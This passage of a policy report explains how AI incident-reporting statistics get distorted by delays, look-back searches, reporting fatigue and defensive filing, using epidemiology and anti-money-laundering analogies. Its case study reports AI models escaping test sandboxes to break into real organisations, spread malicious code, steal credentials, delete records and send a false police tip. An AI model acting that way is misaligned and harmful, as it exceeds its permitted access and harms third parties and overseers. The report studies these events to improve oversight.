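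Trial periods delay information the public needs. That would be a decisive objection if the authority also had to delay its response to incidents, but developers can report from the first day, and officials can investigate and issue warnings while they wait to publish a trend. Withholding the counts as well would be harder to defend in California, because the annual summary may be the public's only official figure. It would be better to publish the first counts with the number of firms reporting and a plain warning against comparing years, much like the one Cooper gave Parliament. Some readers will ignore the warning, but if the state withholds the figures, people will probably rely on press counts instead.

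Regulators can also do some of the practice before reporting becomes mandatory. The EU has a year until the first high-risk rules apply, and national authorities could use that time to send providers the same 20 invented incidents and ask which ones they would report. If German firms would report 15 and Spanish firms 4, the authorities would know that the guidance needed revising, without having delayed any real reports.

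## Backfill: old events and late reports

Backfill means reports that arrive after the period in which their events happened. One form is launch backlog, which is old events reported after the rules change. It makes the first period after the change look too high, as old diagnoses did to the AIDS count in 1993. The other form is late reports, which are ordinary delayed filings. Until they arrive, the latest period looks too low.

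The error in a trend depends on whether the authority sorts events by report date or event date. If it sorts by report date, the first period includes the whole backlog. Steady delays hardly affect these counts, because late reports from earlier months make up for those still to come. If it sorts by event date, old events count toward the months they happened in, but the most recent months are always incomplete.

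### The reporting triangle

Epidemiologists keep track of delays in a table called a reporting triangle, with a row for each month of events and a column for each length of delay. Suppose that 20 incidents happen every month. Companies report 50% of them in the same month, 30% in the next month and 20% in the month after that. At the end of March, the authority has this table:

| Month of event | Reported the same month | One month later | Two months later | Total so far |
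|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 10 | 6 | 4 | 20 |
| February | 10 | 6 | not yet known | 16 |
| March | 10 | not yet known | not yet known | 10 |

The totals in the last column fall from 20 to 16 to 10, so incidents appear to halve between January and March, although they are equally common in both months.

Nowcasting corrects this by estimating the final count for a recent period from the reports that have already arrived. The simplest version is one division:

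**estimated final count = reports so far ÷ share expected by now**

The authority expects half of March's reports by the end of March, so it divides the 10 received so far by 0.5. For February it divides 16 by 0.8, and for January 20 by 1. The estimate for each month is 20 reports. The expected shares come from older months whose reports have all arrived. Insurers use similar tables to estimate claims that haven't reached them yet.

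The authority can also compare months without estimating anything, by counting the reports of each month's incidents after the same amount of time. It had 10 reports of January incidents at the end of January and 10 reports of March incidents at the end of March, so the comparison shows no change. This works only if the authority kept the table it had at the end of January.

The same delays can also produce a false rise. Suppose a mandate starts on 1 January, excludes older events, and publishes its series by report date. The series will show 10 reports in January, 16 in February and 20 in March, because the early counts lack late reports of events from before the mandate. A regulator that excludes old events to avoid a backlog should therefore count the rest by event date.

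### When delays change

The correction works only if companies keep reporting at the speed they used to. If they don't, the size of the error is easy to state:

**estimate ÷ final count = actual share reported by now ÷ expected share**

If companies speed up and report 80% of March's 20 incidents in March, the authority receives 16 reports. It divides them by the old share of 0.5 and estimates 32 incidents, a false rise of 60%. If companies slow down and report only 25% in the same month, the authority receives 5 reports and estimates 10 incidents, so incidents seem to have halved. New York's 72-hour deadline could cause a false rise in California in 2027 if developers start filing in both states at once.

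Division also magnifies random variation. A monthly count of about 10 typically varies by about 3, and dividing by 0.5 doubles that to about 6. If no reports have arrived yet, the formula gives zero however many are on the way. With only a handful of reports a year, California would often have none yet, so comparing years at the same age would probably work better there than nowcasting.

Public health agencies use more complex models, but these depend on similar assumptions about delays. Wolffram, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Collaborative Nowcasting of COVID-19 Hospitalization Incidences in Germany*, tested eight methods in real time from November 2021 to April 2022. Germany counted each hospital admission under the date officials recorded the patient's infection. Someone whose infection was recorded on 1 December and who entered hospital on the 15th therefore raised the figure for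 1 December, and the figures could take weeks or months to settle.

The methods removed much of this bias, but most of the estimates were still slightly too low because the teams had underestimated the effect of very long delays. Nearly all the methods also gave ranges that were too narrow, so the final figure fell outside them more often than it should have. The method that performed best on average over all the days estimated allowed for longer delays than the others did.

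Very long delays are likely to matter even more for AI incidents. The self-driving incidents that Abraham and colleagues studied took 170 days on average to appear in a press-based database. If every incident took exactly that long, only 53% of a year's incidents would be counted by 31 December of that year.

Nowcasting also can't recover events that nobody ever reports. It estimates what the count will be once the late reports are in, and that count may still be far from complete.

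### The searches of 2026

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and attacked Hugging Face. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its old records to find out whether its Claude models had also reached the internet from tests that should have been sealed off. A search of old records for events nobody had noticed or reported is called a look-back search.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs that found three incidents, all identified by 24 July. In each, a model broke into a real organisation's systems after Anthropic had told it that it was in a simulation with no internet access. One of the models uploaded malicious code to PyPI, a public software library, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. By 30 July Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations,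 and neither had noticed anything.

Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, note that after OpenAI's case, developers quickly identified similar incidents that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. Anthropic was one of these developers. No new reporting rule had prompted its search, so its findings were late reports rather than launch backlog. But they arrived in a batch, as a backlog does, which violates a simple nowcast's assumption that reports arrive steadily.

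The first search missed a fourth incident, from January. In a follow-up published on 9 September, Anthropic (2026) explained that it had relied on AI agents for the search, partly because it wanted to disclose quickly. The agents overlooked a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff came across these transcripts in August while gathering material for METR and found the incident in them.

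Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many as before. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. This search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

That is fairly good but not conclusive evidence that few such incidents remain in those records. A search that catches only half of all incidents would still find all four about one time in sixteen. The searchers also already knew what the four looked like, which would help them find similar incidents more than unfamiliar ones.

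The phrase "as severe" also limits the finding. A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described further cases that the company considered much less serious, including the visa applications on a State Department website and the false tip about a murder in Philadelphia. A regulator that reads "no other incidents" in a search report needs to know what severity the company was looking for.

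### What the dates show

The table gives the dates of six incidents, counting the 20 visa applications as one. Most of the dates come from Anthropic's own accounts. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) gives the months of the visa applications. ABC News' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026) gives the date of the false tip, Hoefer gives the time it was detected, and CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) gives the date Anthropic told the police.

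| Incident | Event | Detection | Anthropic told those affected | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems | January | August | By 9 September | 9 September |
| Three break-ins by other Claude models | April to July | By 24 July | From 27 July | 30 July |
| Visa applications on a real website | One in May, 19 in August | By early October | Early October | 9 October |
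| False tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | Late September | 7 October | 9 October |

Where the dates are clear, most of the delay came before detection. An incident from early April would have gone unnoticed for more than three months. Anthropic then took three days to start telling the victims. The false tip went unnoticed for about ten weeks, and the police heard of it within two more weeks. They could hardly have found it themselves, because their website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it, according to ABC News. Better monitoring could have shortened these delays by months, compared with the days that a shorter filing deadline would have saved.

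Better monitoring is coming, and it will make any correction based on past delays inaccurate. Anthropic says its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in the break-ins. Suppose 20 incidents happen each month, and new monitors across the industry raise the share reported in the same month from 10% to 80%. The authority would then receive 16 same-month reports, and a correction based on the old delays would turn them into an estimate of 160 incidents.

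### One set of incidents, two series

These were public disclosures, not filings under a mandate, so the publication date has to stand in for the report date. The second period below runs to July to include all three incidents Anthropic found that month.

| Period in 2026 | Incidents by start of event | Incidents by publication |
|---|---|---|
| January to March | 1 | 0 |
| April to July | 5 | 3 |
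| August and September | 0 | 1 |
| October and November | 0 | 2 |

In the right-hand column, incidents involving Anthropic's models seem to start at the end of July and continue into the autumn. In the middle column, all six had begun by 24 July. A reader of the right-hand column might blame a model released in the summer, while a reader of the middle column would look at how the company was running its tests in the spring.

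The zeros at the bottom of the middle column are not evidence of improvement. Anthropic took about seven months to notice the January incident. At that pace, an October incident would not be noticed until May 2027.

If each visa application counted as a separate incident, the August and September row would contain 19 incidents by event date, and the last row would contain 21 by publication date. An authority has to decide what counts as one incident before it can say when most of the incidents happened.

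Collections compiled from other sources can add another date. *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in the OECD's public incident monitor, covers the break-ins of April to July but is dated 1 September. An analyst who sorted entries by that date would place the break-ins in September, when none of them happened.

A late second report can also be miscounted as a new incident. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, published its finding that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs of the institute's own testing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) followed on 23 October. If both had been filed under a mandate, an authority that failed to link them would have recorded a new incident in October.

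### Why the detection date matters

Without a detection date, outsiders can't tell a company that has just found an old incident from one that has kept quiet about it. Gergely Orosz, who writes a newsletter for software engineers, was suspicious that Anthropic disclosed a three-month-old incident only after OpenAI's case. "Something smells off," he wrote (SAN, *Frontier AI models escaped testing safeguards as Trump weighs regulations*). Anthropic said OpenAI's disclosure had prompted it to look.

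The dates Anthropic has published support that answer, but the company reported them itself. In a letter released by the Office of Rep. Casar (2026), members of Congress asked Anthropic for more detail by 24 August: when each test began, when the model got into other companies' systems, and when Anthropic learned of it. A reporting form could routinely collect this information.

Detection also needs a definition. OpenAI noticed irregular activity in May, well before it disclosed the Hugging Face attack. A company in that position could give the date of the first odd log entry, the date an engineer understood what it meant, or the date a manager agreed. The first date is best for measuring delay because it leaves the company the least room to choose. It may be unfair as the start of a legal deadline, since a company can't report an incident it doesn't yet know about, so a form might also ask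 for the date of confirmation.

### Late information about old incidents

Facts about an incident can arrive late even when the report was prompt. In July, Anthropic described its three incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of alignment, meaning that the models had mostly misunderstood where they were. By September, after further testing, it judged instead that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that suited their task and had been reckless about possible harm. It also disclosed that one model had deleted records at the company it attacked, which it hadn't mentioned in July.

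An official table of causes based on the July account would have shown three operational failures, while the same table in September would have shown three cases of misaligned behaviour. Anyone who compared the July table for one year with the September table for the next might conclude that the nature of AI incidents had changed, when the only difference was how far the investigation had progressed.

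### What the rules should require

Every report needs an event date, a detection date and a report date. The authority can record the report date itself. California's form already asks for the date of the incident, so Cal OES would have to add only a field for the detection date. Some incidents last for weeks, and companies won't always know when they began. The form should accept a start date and an end date, and let the company mark either as an estimate. Otherwise some companies will probably enter the detection date as the event date too, which would make the detection delay look like zero.

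A mandate also needs a stated cut-off, the earliest event date that the trend will include. The natural choice is the day the duty took effect. Each incident category added later should have its own cut-off, because companies will search their records for past cases just as they did at launch. California should also say whether a developer that discovers a 2025 incident in 2027 has to report it, since the 15-day reporting period runs from discovery.

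A cut-off would not have excluded the incidents found by the searches of 2026. All six of Anthropic's incidents happened after California's mandate began on 1 January 2026, so none would have been too old to count even if they had met the state's definition. The form should therefore also have a flag for incidents found by a look-back search. The company should add which records it searched, how many there were, what period they covered, and how serious an event had to be for the search to pick it up. Anthropic published much of this voluntarily. Searches that found nothing are worth reporting too, for the same reason as nil returns.

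Leaving flagged reports out of the delay calculation keeps them from distorting the nowcast. In the earlier example, suppose a search in March finds 12 more incidents from January, bringing that month's total to 32. The share of January's incidents reported in the same month falls from 50% to 31%. An analyst who divides March's 10 reports by that share would estimate 32 incidents for March. That estimate would be right only if someone later searched March's records just as thoroughly, which may never happen.

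A company might flag ordinary late reports if flagged incidents were removed from the main count. The authority should therefore keep every incident after the cut-off in the main count, flagged or not, and publish a second line that excludes the flagged ones. The gap between the lines would show how much of a rise came from searching.

Finally, the authority should keep a dated version of every table it publishes and never simply overwrite one. These invented figures for yearly summaries show why:

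| Year of event | Known by January 2027 | Known by January 2028 | Known by January 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| 2027 | | 8 | 12 |
| 2028 | | | 8 |

If the authority kept only the latest column, incidents would appear to have fallen by a third in 2028, from 12 to 8. The first figures published for each year are 6, 8 and 8, so 2028 looked much like 2027 did at the same stage. Unless Cal OES includes updated totals for earlier years in each annual summary, readers may mistake late reports of 2026 incidents for new incidents in 2027.

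Another option is to count only incidents reported within a fixed time of the event, such as 12 months, so that each year's incidents have the same amount of time to be reported. All six of Anthropic's incidents became public within about eight months, so a 12-month window would have included them. However, the figure for 2026 wouldn't be final until the end of 2027, and the trend would never include incidents that took longer than 12 months to find.

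To avoid identifying companies, the authority could keep the exact dates for its own analysis and publish quarters.

### Should old events count?

There is a good case for leaving old events out altogether, because many involve systems that nobody uses any more. Anthropic has studied its January incident less closely than the others, partly because it found that incident later and partly because the model involved was an early version of an older model, trained quite differently.

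Counting old events also penalises companies that search for them. A developer that searches 481 million transcripts and reports four incidents appears more dangerous than a competitor that searches none and reports nothing. If old logs can only hurt a company, it has a reason to delete them sooner. Some developers have no logs to search. Matias and Zhang point out that releasing a model's weights openly makes it harder for the developer to observe incidents. Look-back searches will therefore make models that run on a company's own servers look worse than models that people download and run themselves.

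But the January incident is also the best reason to want old reports, because they can reveal a fault that is still there. All four break-ins happened in tests built by the same outside partner, and in all four a misconfiguration had left internet access open. If somebody had noticed the first one in January, Anthropic might have fixed the fault before the other three happened. In July, Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the first day of the search, before it had confirmed any incident.

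Late reports also help victims. One of the models stole login details from a security company and used them to get further into its systems. A company that doesn't know about such a theft, even an old one, has no reason to change its passwords.

These arguments concern different uses of a report, so a regulator doesn't have to choose between them. It can require developers to report any serious old incident they find. The regulator can then act on the report immediately and list the incident in a separate table that is excluded from the trend. That table should appear on the same page as the main one. Otherwise, a low headline figure would look like concealment once a journalist found the old incidents.

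A rule can require developers to report old incidents they find without requiring them to search for more. A permanent duty to search everything would be expensive, especially for small firms. It would be better to require a search only when a serious incident reveals a fault other developers may share, as OpenAI's did in July. The regulator could then ask all of them to search the same months for the same kind of event and report by the same date. The resulting spike in reports would have a known cause, and a developer that searched thoroughly would no longer stand out just for having searched.

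## Reporting fatigue, defensive filing and publicity

Launch effects fade, but people's willingness to report keeps changing. Reporting fatigue makes the data less complete, because reporters lose the time or the will to file. Defensive filing adds reports of little value, because firms report doubtful events to avoid penalties for not reporting. Publicity about one kind of incident can make people report more of that kind for a while.

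These changes can hide one another. Suppose 100 qualifying events happen every year and developers report 60 of them. Later, tired staff report only 40, while nervous lawyers add 30 reports of events that don't qualify. The total rises from 60 to 70, although reports of qualifying events have fallen by a third.

### Fatigue among doctors

Reporting fatigue is hard to measure because doctors send in nothing both when they have seen no cases and when they have had no time to report the cases they saw. The Health and Occupation Research network (THOR), run from the University of Manchester, has faced this problem for decades. Its specialists voluntarily report new illnesses they believe work has caused or made worse. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, uses the reports in its annual statistics.

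HSE's *Background Quality Report* explains how the scheme limits the work it asks of doctors. Only about 15 to 20 doctors in each of its two main branches, for lung and skin disease, report every month. The others report for one randomly assigned month a year, and the researchers multiply their cases by 12. Even so, about a fifth of participants don't respond in their assigned month. About 66% of eligible chest physicians agreed to take part, so the scheme gets responses from roughly half of those eligible.

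Reported occupational asthma fell by about 7% a year between 1999 and 2014, or about two-thirds in total. The raw count would have fallen just as far if the true number of cases had stayed the same and doctors had become 7% less likely each year to report one. HSE's figure comes from a statistical model that allows for changes in who reports and how they behave, so the fall is more likely to be real. But a model can only correct for behaviour that shows up in the data. It would be hard to adjust for a doctor who still returned the card every year but listed fewer of the cases.

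Reporting to THOR also fell during the COVID-19 pandemic, and according to Van Tongeren (2025) the team was still working to bring it back to its earlier level. Other demands on doctors' attention may also have reduced reporting in Germany. *Prescribing trends and spontaneous reporting patterns of adverse drug reactions* describes a fall between 2021 and 2022 in reports of side effects from drugs for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, and suggests that people may have been reporting reactions to vaccines instead. An AI company's safety team could likewise leave small incidents unreported for months while it dealt with a large one.

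People can also tire of repeated questioning. In household studies of diarrhoea in several populations, people reported less illness the longer they took part, whatever treatment they received.

Workload only partly explains underreporting. *Underreporting of workers' injuries or illnesses and contributing factors*, a systematic review, includes a study of 699 surgeons in which those who hadn't heard about colleagues' experiences of reporting were less likely to report their own injuries to management. The evidence on working hours was mixed. Medical residents who worked longer hours reported fewer of their injuries, but in another study hospital staff who worked more than 80 hours a fortnight were more likely to report pain. A regulator that sees filings drop should therefore ask reporters why before assuming that a shorter form will solve the problem.

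### Does reporting fade as a product ages?

In 1984 J. C. P. Weber described how British reports of side effects from seven anti-inflammatory drugs peaked around the end of each drug's second year on the market and then declined. Researchers call this the Weber effect. Many have treated it as a general rule, which would mean that a fall in reports about an ageing product is weak evidence about its safety.

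Weber himself explained the decline more narrowly. He attributed it to fewer reports of mild reactions and said doctors kept reporting serious ones at a fairly constant rate (quoted in Hoffman, Dimbil and colleagues, 2014, *The Weber Effect*). British guidelines at the time also told doctors to watch new drugs especially closely for two years, which may partly explain when reports peaked.

Hoffman and colleagues looked for the pattern in 334,984 reports to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about 62 drugs approved from 2006 to 2010. On average, reports rose for about three quarters after approval and then stayed fairly level. The team had enough data on 42 drugs to test for a decline from the end of the second year to the end of the fourth. Reports fell significantly for six of them and rose significantly for 14.

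That study had no data on how many people took each drug, so it could compare report counts but not rates. Arora, Jalali and Vohora (2017), in *Relevance of the Weber effect in contemporary pharmacovigilance of oncology drugs*, studied 15 drugs, nearly all for cancer, and partly filled this gap by dividing reports by estimated sales for seven of them. None of the 15 matched Weber's pattern exactly over five years. Among the seven, reports per unit sold fell in the second year for five, and only one drug had a second-year peak.

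Dividing reports by sales can change the trend, as it did for pemetrexed, a cancer drug. The number of reports peaked in the second year, as Weber's pattern predicts, but reports per unit sold fell in every year of the study. Doctors may have been losing interest in reporting from the start, while growing sales raised the count at first. They may also have been learning to use the drug more safely, and the sales estimates were rough.

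More recent work is also mixed. *Diverging Safety Signals*, a study of European reports on three drugs for spinal muscular atrophy, found the Weber effect for only one of them. It lists patients switching to another drug as one possible reason for the decline in that drug's reports. Some researchers use the term very loosely. *Computational pharmacovigilance of tranexamic acid* describes a "typical" Weber effect in reports that ran from 2004 and peaked in 2019, long after the second-year peak the term refers to.

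An AI regulator therefore shouldn't apply a standard correction for a product's age. If reports about a two-year-old model fall, customers may have moved to a newer one. Reports per hour of use would help distinguish a drop in use from a drop in reporting, as sales data did for pemetrexed.

### Publicity

Drug researchers distinguish two ways that attention to a danger can increase reports. *Characterization of Antineoplastic Agents Inducing Taste and Smell Disorders* defines the notoriety effect as a rise in reports of the side effect that is in the news, and the ripple effect as a rise in reports about similar drugs.

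Studies of single drugs have often found such rises. For example, FDA researchers saw a large increase in reports of muscle breakdown linked to statins, a class of cholesterol drugs, after an alert about one statin. *Stimulated Reporting* (Hoffman, Demakas and colleagues, 2014) examined 100 drugs with FDA alerts to see whether this was typical. Where there was enough earlier data, it also assigned the drug a sham alert, dated five quarters before the real one, and compared reporting after each.

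| Reports compared | Period before and after | Rose at least 50% after real alert | Rose at least 50% after sham alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reports on 43 drugs | Two quarters | 7 | 7 |
| All reports on 43 drugs | Four quarters | 12 | 12 |
| Named side effect, 61 drug pairings | Two quarters | 10 | 14 |
| Named side effect, 61 drug pairings | Four quarters | 17 | 33 |

The team concluded that alerts did not generally raise reporting. This is good evidence against assuming that every warning causes a surge, but the comparison is weakened because the four quarters after a sham alert are also the four quarters before the real one. If the FDA issued an alert because reports of a side effect were climbing, the climb would count as a rise after the sham alert and give the real alert a high starting point. If this happened often, it would produce a large gap like the one in the last row. The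 study therefore can't rule out that publicity increased reports of the side effects named in the alerts.

Publicity about the Hugging Face attack led other AI developers to search for similar events, and may have made engineers quicker to recognise an agent leaving its test environment. It gave them no particular reason to report more cases of harmful medical advice. A regulator that publishes incidents by type can see whether a rise is confined to the type in the news. Such a rise could still reflect a real increase in incidents, because the same faulty test setup or model may be causing them at several companies.

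### Defensive filing and the boy who cried wolf

Banks must tell the government about transactions that may be money laundering. Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, used a mathematical model to show how heavy fines for failing to report can make the reports useless. The model has four steps:

1. The bank decides whether to pay for checking a transaction. A check shows whether the transaction looks suspicious or clean, but it is sometimes wrong.
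2. The bank decides whether to file a report. The report shows that the bank chose to file but not how suspicious it was.
3. The government decides how hard to investigate, knowing only whether there is a report.
4. If investigators prove laundering that the bank didn't report, the bank pays a fine. It pays nothing for reporting an innocent customer.

A bank that cares only about its costs will report even a clean-looking transaction when

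**fine × chance it is laundering anyway × chance investigators prove it > cost of filing**

Suppose that one transaction in 100 is laundering, and that a check costs $10 and is right 90% of the time. Investigators uncover 10% of the laundering that the bank doesn't report. About one clean-looking transaction in 890 is still laundering, so the bank's expected loss from not reporting it is the fine divided by about 8,900. These invented figures give the following limits:

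| Cost of filing a report | Smallest fine that makes checking worthwhile | Fine above which the bank reports everything |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $23,100 | $892,000 |
| $1 | $11,200 | $8,900 |

In Takáts's model, when filing a report costs $100, any fine between the two limits makes the bank check its transactions and report only the suspicious ones. About one report in 12 then concerns real laundering. With a fine of $1 million, the bank reports every transaction and the share drops to one in 100, so investigators could do as well by picking transactions at random. The chance of prosecuting laundering is then the same as with no reports, and society is worse off than with no fines because the bank still pays for checks and paperwork.

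No fine works when filing costs only $1, because any fine large enough to make the bank check its transactions also makes it report all of them.

More investigation has the same effect as a larger fine. If investigators uncovered 20% of unreported laundering instead of 10%, the upper limit in the first row would halve to $446,000. Takáts therefore concludes that fines should fall as a crime becomes more harmful, because the government will already be investigating it more.

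### How well the evidence fits

American data from the years around 2000 are consistent with the model. Fines rose steeply, and yearly filings by banks and similar institutions, which had grown by an average of about 20,000 a year from 1997 to 2000, grew by about 45,000 a year from 2001 to 2004. Federal money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined, although estimates of the amount laundered were steady. In 2005 the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), which receives the reports, worried that banks were filing them "regardless of whether the conduct or transaction identified is suspicious".

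This doesn't prove that fines caused the decline. Prosecutors' priorities may have changed, especially after the attacks of September 2001, and a report can help investigators without leading to a money-laundering charge. In *Attempts to Dodge Drowning in Data*, Unger and van Waarden (2009) found that reports had increased in most countries while the quality of the information fell. They also found that the Netherlands had avoided this problem, so defensive filing isn't inevitable.

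The best evidence against a simple version of the theory comes from Italy. In *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (2019), Gara, Manaresi and colleagues compared changes in reporting at inspected banks with changes at other banks. Inspections led banks to file more reports, especially when the authorities followed up with action. The increase was not confined to low-quality reports, so pressure on reporters can produce useful information as well as noise.

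Unlike banks, which report on their customers, AI developers usually report on their own products, so they are more tempted to stay silent than the banks in Takáts's model. In California, where the definition is narrow and the maximum penalty is $1 million, underreporting seems a bigger risk than overreporting. Defensive filing seems more likely in Europe, where a cautious lawyer could read "indirectly" to cover many events.

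The clearest sign of defensive filing is a fall in the share of reports that meet the definition. If reports rise from 60 to 90 while the share that qualifies falls from 80% to 50%, the number of qualifying reports falls from 48 to 45, and the whole increase comes from reports that do not meet the definition. The authority can only see this if it classifies every report, or a random sample, the same way each year.

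### Comparing serious and minor events

Tired reporters will probably stop filing minor events first. Weber saw this with side effects, and Britain's legally required workplace injury reports show a similar difference by severity. HSE's *Data Sources* lists under-reporting as a weakness of those reports, except for deaths.

If reports of serious AI incidents stay at 40 a year while reports of minor ones fall from 200 to 100, reporting fatigue is a likely explanation. If serious incident reports had also halved, a real improvement or a drop in use would be more plausible.

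The comparison can mislead when safety work targets minor faults. A developer might fix the bug behind half its minor incidents without affecting the serious ones, and the figures would look like reporting fatigue. A change in the definition can produce the same pattern. In April 2012 Britain raised the threshold at which employers had to report an injury from more than three days off work to more than seven, which removed many minor injuries from the count. Serious AI incidents may also be too rare for the comparison.

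Looking at each reporter separately can help explain a fall in the total. *ROI THOR 2017 annual report* (2017), from Ireland's Health and Safety Authority, charts cases and nil returns separately, as well as the number of cases per active reporter. If several reporters have stopped responding while the rest send in as many cases as before, the cause is probably lower participation. But nil returns can also result from fatigue, since "nothing to report" is the quickest answer to give.

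### Auditing a sample of logs

An audit measures completeness more directly. The authority, or an auditor it trusts, takes a random sample of a developer's records, applies the case definition and checks whether the developer reported each incident it finds.

Because incidents are rare, a random sample of all agent sessions would contain almost none. Sampling mainly from the sessions that monitoring software has flagged is more efficient. Suppose a developer has 10,000 alerts in a year and an auditor reads 500 of them, finding five qualifying incidents. The estimate for all the alerts would be about 100 incidents, but the true number could plausibly be from about 30 to 230. If the auditor reads 5,000 alerts and finds 50 incidents, the range narrows to about 80 to 120. If the developer had reported 20 of those 50, completeness among flagged incidents would be about 40%.

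A smaller sample of unflagged sessions is still necessary because monitors miss some incidents. Even that sample won't cover harm that never appears in the logs, such as an injury to someone who followed an agent's advice.

To measure a trend, the auditor needs to use the same method every year. Suppose reports fall from 60 to 40, and audits show that completeness has fallen from 60% to 40%. Dividing each count by its completeness gives 100 events in both years, so the apparent improvement was entirely due to reporting fatigue. If completeness had stayed at 60%, the same fall in reports would mean that events had fallen from 100 to about 67.

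The Italian results also suggest that a developer will file more reports once inspectors have visited, so starting an audit programme can increase reports even if incidents do not increase. In Europe, where Article 73 will cover many firms, the authority could estimate this effect by auditing a few randomly chosen developers each year and comparing them with the others. With only a handful of developers to audit in California, it would be simpler to audit all of them from the beginning.

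### Capture-recapture

When a second source records the same kind of event, an analyst can estimate how many events both sources missed. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. For example, they mark and release some fish, then check what share of a later catch is marked.

Suppose developers file 30 reports under a mandate, each about a different event. An independent source, such as a register of complaints from customers, contains 20 events, and 12 of them are also among the 30. The mandate has therefore captured 12 of the 20 events in the other source, or 60%. If it captured the same share of all events, then 30 is 60% of the total:

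**estimated events = 30 × 20 ÷ 12 = 50**

Of those 50 events, 12 are in both sources, 18 are only in the mandate's reports and 8 are only in the register. That makes 38 known events and leaves 12 that nobody recorded.

With such small numbers, the estimate is rough. If there really were 50 events, chance could easily produce an overlap of 9 to 15, giving estimates from 67 down to 40. If the analyst fails to recognise two of the 12 shared events because the sources describe them differently, the estimate rises to 60. Both sources also have to use the same definition and cover the same period.

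The hardest condition to meet is independence, meaning that an event in one source is no more likely than any other to be in the second. Conspicuous incidents usually break this condition. Suppose there were really 100 events, of which 36 were dramatic and 64 were obscure:

| | Events | In the mandate's reports | In the independent source | In both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dramatic | 36 | 24 | 18 | 12 |
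| Obscure | 64 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 30 | 20 | 12 |

The totals are the same as before, so the formula still gives 50 events and a completeness of 60%, but the true figures are 100 and 30%. The method works well for dramatic events (24 × 18 ÷ 12 = 36) but barely detects the obscure ones because both sources overlook them. The large overlap between the sources makes reporting under the mandate look more complete than it is.

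Press-based collections such as the AI Incident Database are likely to have this problem, since an incident that attracts journalists also attracts regulators, and a news story may prompt the company to file. Dependence can occasionally have the opposite effect. If developers that report an incident also compensate the victims, those victims may never complain publicly. The overlap will then be too small and the estimate too high.

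Analysts can reduce the bias by estimating serious and minor events separately, or by adding a third source, as the Belgian study of Legionnaires' disease did. If the bias stays about the same, a change in estimated completeness is still informative. If the estimate drops from 60% to 40% in a year and the sources work as before, analysts can reasonably suspect fatigue, even if neither figure is accurate.

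A survey can provide a check on reporting without matching individual events. According to its web page *Data sources*, HSE sponsors questions on workplace injury in the Labour Force Survey, which reaches around 36,000 households a quarter. If employers reported fewer injuries while workers described as many as before, that would suggest reporting had worsened. A similar survey of businesses that use AI agents could cover incidents that never reached a regulator, though few of these businesses would have seen anything as serious as a critical safety incident.

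### More alerts than people can read

For AI developers, fatigue may set in well before anyone starts a report. Sidhu and colleagues warn that large numbers of automated alerts create heavy work for the people who must check them. Anthropic's search of its old records flagged 9.2 million transcripts. Spending one minute on each would have kept nearly 80 people busy for a year.

A company with too many alerts can hire reviewers, use AI to review them, leave some unread or make its monitor less sensitive. The last two choices lower the number of incidents found, and people outside the company may not notice.

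Suppose a developer has 10,000 alerts in one year and its staff review 2,000 chosen at random, finding 40 incidents. The next year it has 50,000 alerts, and the staff again review 2,000 and find 40. The reported count hasn't changed, but the estimated number of incidents has risen from 200 to 1,000. A regulator could spot this by asking each year for the number of alerts raised, alerts reviewed and incidents confirmed. It should also ask how the developer chose which alerts to review, since the calculation fails if staff read the most worrying ones first.

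### Reports drafted by AI

AI can also write the reports. FinCEN estimated that a bank employee needed half an hour to three hours to complete a report on a suspicious transaction. An AI system with access to the logs could probably draft an incident report in minutes. This should reduce fatigue, because minor events would be quick to report. But it also brings a company closer to the case in the bottom row of the table on fines, where filing is so easy that reporting everything is the safest policy. Takáts warned in 2006 that new technology could have this effect on banks.

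Both effects raise the count, so a sudden increase after developers adopt such tools could mean more complete reporting, more noise or both. The authority could ask on the form whether AI drafted the report and whether a person decided that the event qualified. It could then compare the share of qualifying reports in each group.

The damage may be less than the model predicts. Takáts assumed that a short report can't convey how suspicious a bank was, and that nobody can reconstruct the bank's information later. But AI incident reports can include the logs themselves, and the authority can use AI to sort them. Weak reports with good evidence attached are much less of a burden than the same number of unexplained forms. Sorting will still fail if the drafts are wrong, and a fluent report can make a trivial event sound alarming.

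### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Problem it mainly addresses | Risk to the series |
|---|---|---|
| Short form for minor events, full form for serious ones | Fatigue | Companies call borderline events minor to save work |
| Batch reports for minor events | Fatigue | Fifty events become one report |
| Feedback to reporters | Fatigue | Reports rise for whatever the feedback features |
| One filing for several authorities | Fatigue | Events that qualify in only one place enter every count |
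| Lower penalties for honest failures to report | Defensive filing | Companies search less carefully |
| Protection for what a report reveals | Silence | Completeness jumps when the protection starts |

Tiered forms are probably the easiest place to start. Sidhu and colleagues note that the European Commission's template requires little information about causes at first and leaves the root cause for a final report. They suggest that details that are hard to establish early, such as the number of users harmed, could be optional or submitted later. The dates, the kind of harm and the reason the event qualifies should stay compulsory at every tier because the series depends on them.

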